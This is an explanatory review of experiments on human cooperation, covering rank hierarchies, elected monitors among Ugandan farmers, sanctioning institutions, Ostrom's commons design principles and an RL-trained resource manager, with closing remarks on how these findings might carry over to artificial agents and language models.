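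### When rank lowers cooperation

Rank can also hurt cooperation between two people. In *Hierarchy is Detrimental for Human Cooperation*, Cronin, Acheson and colleagues (2015) ranked people in groups of ten by their scores in a quiz, arithmetic and Tetris. Other groups had random ranks or none. Of the 240 participants, 180 then played nine rounds of a cooperation game, each with a different partner.

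Each partner had 20 units and could put any number of them into a pot. If the pot reached 20, it became 40. Otherwise they lost what they had put in. The higher-ranked partner proposed how to divide the 40, and a partner who refused could compete for all of it in a lottery that favoured the higher rank. In pairs without ranks, both partners had equal chances in the lottery.

Unranked pairs reached the target more often than ranked pairs, and the gap grew over the nine rounds. Random ranks did as much harm as earned ones. Most of the decline came from lower-ranked players, who contributed less as the game went on.

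Their reluctance made sense. When two partners were eight or nine ranks apart, a self-interested higher-ranked player would offer only 4 of the 40 units, and the lottery was worth no more than that to the lower-ranked player. A lower-ranked player who had contributed half of the 20 units would therefore lose 6. Both could still gain if the lower-ranked player contributed much less. For example, if that player put in 3 and the other put in 17, they would gain 1 and 19. Higher-ranked players did contribute more over time, but often not enough. Rank made it harder for a pair to agree on how much each should contribute, which is a different problem from a prisoner's dilemma.

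Antonioni, Pereda and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative hierarchy maintains cooperation in asymmetric games*, found that the harm depended on how people had got their rank. They ran sessions of 24 people, with 264 participants in total. In most sessions, groups of four first played 15 rounds of a game in which their contributions were doubled and split equally among them. In some of these sessions, the researchers then ranked people by their own earnings, which favours those who free-ride on their group. In others, they ranked people mainly by their group's total earnings. In the remaining sessions, they skipped this game and assigned ranks at random.

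Everyone then played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with each of five partners. The basic payoffs were 4, 3, 2 and 1, and each player's own payoff was multiplied by between 2 and 5, depending on their rank. People cooperated less when ranks reflected individual earnings than when ranks reflected group earnings or were random. Cooperation was similar in the latter two versions (p = .618).

Antonioni and colleagues think players used rank to judge each other's reputations. After the individual contest, a high rank suggested that someone had exploited their group, and people tended to cooperate more with low-ranked partners. After the group contest, a high rank suggested that someone had cooperated, and people tended to cooperate more with high-ranked partners.

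However, the experiment shows only that a hierarchy based on group performance did no worse than a random one. It had no version without ranks, so it can't show that such a hierarchy does no harm. In the random version, partners of equal rank cooperated more than partners of different ranks, which suggests that inequality had some effect. The random sessions also took place months later, with volunteers from a different pool.

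Rank affected payoffs differently in the two experiments, which may explain why random ranks seemed more harmful in the earlier one. A high-ranked player in Cronin and colleagues' game could take most of what the pair had produced. In Antonioni and colleagues' game, rank changed only a player's own payoff, so a low-ranked player had no reason to fear losing a share to a higher-ranked one.

Lozano and colleagues suggest another explanation for the harm Cronin and colleagues found, which is that participants couldn't change their rank. In Lozano and colleagues' model, individuals moved up or down by winning or losing fights. Fixed ranks can't fully explain the harm, because ranks were also fixed while Antonioni and colleagues' participants played the prisoner's dilemma. But an experiment by Rosokha, Lyu and colleagues (2024) supports the idea that mobility matters. People competed for political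 power, which determined how they divided the gains from cooperation. Cooperation quickly broke down when those who already held power had an advantage in the next contest.

Cronin and colleagues also note that chimpanzees, which live in steep hierarchies, cooperate less readily than some more egalitarian primates. However, *Despotism promotes dyadic cooperation through enhanced interdependencies in non-human primate societies* (2026) argues that close dependence can support cooperation in pairs even in despotic societies, and says the evidence that hierarchy helps human organisations is mixed.

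### Elected monitors in Uganda

None of these high-ranking players had the job of punishing free-riders. Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman tested that role in an experiment with 1,543 Ugandan farmers from 50 producer cooperatives, described in F1000's *Legitimate authority?* (2011). Farmers received money and chose how much to keep and how much to put into a fund that benefited everyone. Some groups had no monitor. Others had a single monitor, elected by the group or chosen by lottery, who could punish members.

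Contributions rose when there was a monitor, and they rose further and stayed higher when the farmers had elected the monitor. *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation* (Grossman and Baldassarri, 2012) reports the same advantage for elected monitors over those chosen by lottery.

The election also affected who became a monitor. As F1000 points out, elected monitors were disproportionately male, born locally, richer and better educated, and farmers may have responded partly to these traits. But Grossman and Baldassarri ruled out several usual explanations for why elections help, and attributed much of the effect to legitimacy, meaning that people accept the monitor's right to punish them.

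The farmers' behaviour outside the game fits this interpretation. According to Washington Monthly's *How Politics Can Make People Cooperate* (2013), members also cooperated more in their own cooperatives when they saw the leadership as legitimate. This evidence is weaker, because a cooperative's success, whatever its cause, probably makes its leaders seem more legitimate.

Putting one person in charge of punishment doesn't always help. *Strike one hundred to educate one* (2021) cites a meta-analysis in which punishment by peers worked better than punishment by a central authority, along with evidence that the result reverses when the authority is elected. In *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment* (2016), players had imperfect information about what others had contributed. Giving one person the sole right to punish stopped the punishment of cooperators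 but didn't raise cooperation.

An authority can also be legitimate without being elected. Goist and Kern (2018) found that traditional institutions increased cooperation in Buganda, a kingdom within Uganda, apparently because people expected local elites to reward them for cooperating.

Karl Sigmund, whose population model left open who would keep the enforcers in check, called the elected monitor "an early step towards institutionalized sanctioning". The experiment only partly addresses that problem, because its monitors decided whom to punish but could not deplete a fishery or raise a tax.

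### Choosing to live under sanctions

Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let people move between a group with sanctions and one without (*The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, 2006). Only about a third of the participants chose the group with sanctions at first. Over 30 rounds, contributions in the other group collapsed, and almost everyone moved to the group with sanctions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues later adapted this experiment for language models.

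Many people who had contributed little in the sanction-free group began contributing much more as soon as they switched to the sanctioning group. This suggests that the institution itself raised contributions and didn't simply attract more cooperative people. The sanctioning group earned less at first because its members spent so much on punishment. Once most of them contributed, they rarely had to punish anyone, and their group earned more than the other. Participants could see this because they received information about both groups.

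*Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016) reports one way around second-order free-riding, in which people cooperate but leave the punishing to others. When people could transfer their power to punish, cooperators who didn't want to punish gave it to members who did. These groups sustained cooperation, while groups in which everyone kept their own power failed to overcome free-riding.

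Groups can even choose a punisher without discussing it. In *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015) varied the cost of punishing across group members. People tended to leave punishment to whoever could do it most cheaply, and that person often punished even at a net loss. A reward-maximising agent would not punish at a loss, so this kind of volunteer cannot replace the tax that pays Hooper and colleagues' supervisor.

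Michael Kosfeld, Akira Okada and Arno Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, tested an arrangement closer to the theory of stable coalitions. Four players each decided whether to join an organisation that would punish any member who didn't contribute in full. The organisation took effect only if everyone who had joined then agreed to it. Players who stayed out could contribute as little as they liked.

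In one version, each unit contributed returned 0.4 to every player, for which Kolstad's rule gives a stable coalition of three. Each of the three members would earn 1.2 per unit, compared with 1 if nobody contributed, so self-interested members should go ahead without the fourth player, who would earn 2.2 by not contributing. Many people refused, often voting down an organisation that left someone out, and most of the organisations that formed included all four players.

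Refusing lowered the payoff of each of the three players by 0.2 per unit, but it also gave the fourth player a reason to join, since someone who expects the others to refuse earns 1 by staying out and 1.6 by joining. In theory, the threat to refuse isn't credible, as with treaties that need every country's signature. People made it credible by giving up money to avoid an unfair result.

Agreement may also make sanctions work better once they exist. *Punishment*, a 2019 review, cites several experiments in which punishment did more for cooperation when people had decided on it by consensus. It suggests that ordinary punishment experiments may have had mixed results partly because they gave people no way to decide by consensus.

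### What people copy

Social learning has been less effective than hierarchy or sanctions at promoting cooperation among people, at least within a single group. In *Social learning and the demise of costly cooperation in humans*, Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West (2017) varied what players in a public goods game could learn about one another. Information about others never increased cooperation and usually reduced it. Contributions were lowest when people could see how the most successful players behaved.

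The researchers found that participants preferred to copy successful players rather than common behaviour, which matches the theory of copying success within a single group. In Gürerk and colleagues' experiment, people could instead compare two groups. The more cooperative group eventually earned more, so the same wish to do better led people towards cooperation.

In some population models, grids and other networks help cooperation by making individuals copy only their neighbours. Carlos Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested whether they also help people cooperate. About half of the 1,229 participants played on a grid, and the others on a network where some had many more neighbours. Cooperation was about the same on both, and no higher than expected without a network.

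Contrary to the rule in the models, the participants paid little attention to how much their neighbours earned. Whether they cooperated depended mostly on how many neighbours had cooperated in the previous round and on their own last choice. Two years earlier, Arne Traulsen and colleagues had found in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* that people on a small grid changed strategy at random far more often than most models assume. Random changes break up the clusters that protect cooperators.

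A fixed network can still help if cooperation is valuable enough. David Rand and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, found stable cooperation when the ratio of benefit to cost was greater than the number of neighbours. If the benefit is six times the cost, for example, each person can have at most five neighbours. A small workshop, with few neighbours and large benefits, fits this condition better than a large fishery does.

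Letting people change partners seems to work more reliably. Antonioni and colleagues cite two experiments in which active partner choice established cooperation, as it did in the simulations where agents drop defectors. Partner choice has the same drawback on a commons, where a rejected partner can keep fishing.

### Ostrom's reply to Hardin

Many real herders make rules for their shared pastures, which the herders in Hardin's account can't do. In *Governing the Commons*, Elinor Ostrom (1990) compared communities that had managed shared resources for generations with others that had failed. One of the successes was Törbel, a Swiss village whose residents had written down rules for their summer pastures by 1517. No one could send more cows up the mountain than they could feed through the winter. A local official fined those who broke the rule and kept half of each fine.

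That official resembles the paid supervisor in Hooper and colleagues' theory, but was paid from fines instead of a tax. The rule also made cheating easy to detect, because neighbours could see how many cows someone kept over the winter. Other alpine communities require farmers to do communal work in proportion to the animals they send to graze.

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2002), in *Appropriating the Commons*, describe Ostrom's field studies as a challenge to Hardin's pessimism. However, Hardin and Ostrom were partly describing different situations. Hardin's pasture is open to all, whereas a village pasture with members and rules is common property. Cox, Ostrom and Walker complain that scholars after Hardin used "common property" for resources that anyone may exploit. The textbook *Sustaining the Commons* says Ostrom showed that the conventional economic view was incomplete, which is consistent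 with tragedies still occurring where people have no way to organise.

Ostrom drew eight "design principles" from the long-lasting cases:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries are.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people's duties match their benefits.
3. Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
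5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offences.
6. Users have quick and cheap ways to settle disputes.
7. Governments respect the users' right to organise.
8. Larger systems organise these tasks in several layers.

These principles combine hierarchy and coalitions. Defining the group keeps outsiders from taking the benefits, and the same exclusion stabilises Aşan and Sanver's clubs. Monitors have authority over members, who have some authority over them in turn. Penalties are much milder than under grim trigger.

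In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010), Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás checked the principles against 91 later studies. They found good support overall and split three principles into more precise parts. For instance, they separated clear membership from clear resource boundaries, because a community can have a clear list of members but no clear boundary around its forest. Jacopo Baggio and colleagues (2016) compared 69 fisheries, forests and irrigation systems and found that clear rules about membership mattered more when the resource moved around, as fish do, while monitoring mattered more when it stayed in one place.

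Such comparisons can't prove that the principles cause success. A community whose members already trust one another may find it easier both to set up monitoring and to preserve its forest. Researchers also tend to miss resources that collapsed early.

Tara Slough and colleagues (2021) tested one principle in *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*. They ran coordinated trials among communities that shared forests or water in Brazil, China, Costa Rica, Liberia, Peru and Uganda. Governments and charities introduced monitoring in 400 randomly chosen communities, and the researchers compared them with 347 others.

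Most of the 400 communities monitored their resource regularly over the following year. Across the six countries, monitoring modestly reduced use of the resource and modestly increased users' knowledge and satisfaction. Random assignment makes this the strongest causal evidence from real commons. The experiment also shows that outsiders can start a monitoring system, even though Ostrom's successful communities mostly developed their own.

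The effect is much smaller than those in most simulations. A simulated monitor usually comes with automatic penalties and perfect records, whereas these trials introduced monitoring without the other seven principles. A year is also short compared with the centuries that Törbel's rules have been in place.

### From artificial agents to people, and back

Raphael Koster and colleagues (2025) tested a different kind of authority in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*. A manager repeatedly divided a shared resource among several players. Each player could keep their share or return some of it, and whatever they returned grew before the next round. If players returned too little, the pool ran out.

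The researchers trained neural networks to imitate human players. They then used reinforcement learning to train a manager on these simulated players, rewarding it for the players' total earnings. Finally, they had it manage real people. The manager sustained the resource better than simple rules such as always giving equal shares, and it produced a larger and more equal surplus.

The manager gave generously when the pool was full and more selectively when it was low. It gave less to players who had kept too much, but only temporarily, so they had a reason and the means to start contributing again. This resembles Ostrom's graduated penalties, although nobody had programmed the manager to use them. The researchers also wrote a simpler version of its policy that they could explain to players, who preferred it.

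Unlike a king, the manager was rewarded in training for the players' earnings and couldn't keep any of the resource. The experiment therefore shows that an authority with these incentives can learn how to allocate a commons, but it doesn't show that a self-interested one would do so.

The manager worked because its simulated players behaved enough like people. If the researchers had trained it on purely self-interested learners, it might have learned a policy suited to players who cooperate much less than people do. Conversely, an institution that relies on human reactions may fail among artificial agents that don't share them.

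Legitimacy is one such reaction. A Q-learner responds to the size and probability of a fine, so an election can affect it only by changing one of these or what it learns about the monitor. Gürerk and colleagues' result should transfer more easily, because sanctions can make contributing more profitable for any agent. But a reward-maximising agent wouldn't give up reward to punish others unless it benefited later, and it wouldn't reject Kosfeld and colleagues' three-member organisation because it seemed unfair. Designers would have to build in these motives, as researchers did with the agents that disliked inequality, or fund enforcement in another way.

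Language models are harder to compare with people, because they have learned from human writing and may reproduce human reactions in some settings but not in others. People, like the models in earlier experiments, are sensitive to wording. Cox, Ostrom and Walker cite a 1995 experiment by James Andreoni in which people cooperated more when the instructions described their choice as helping others than when they described the same choice as harming them. But when language models played Gürerk and colleagues' game, they preferred to reward one another, while people had mostly punished. To find out whether elected monitors would improve cooperation among language models, researchers will therefore have to run the Ugandan experiment with them.
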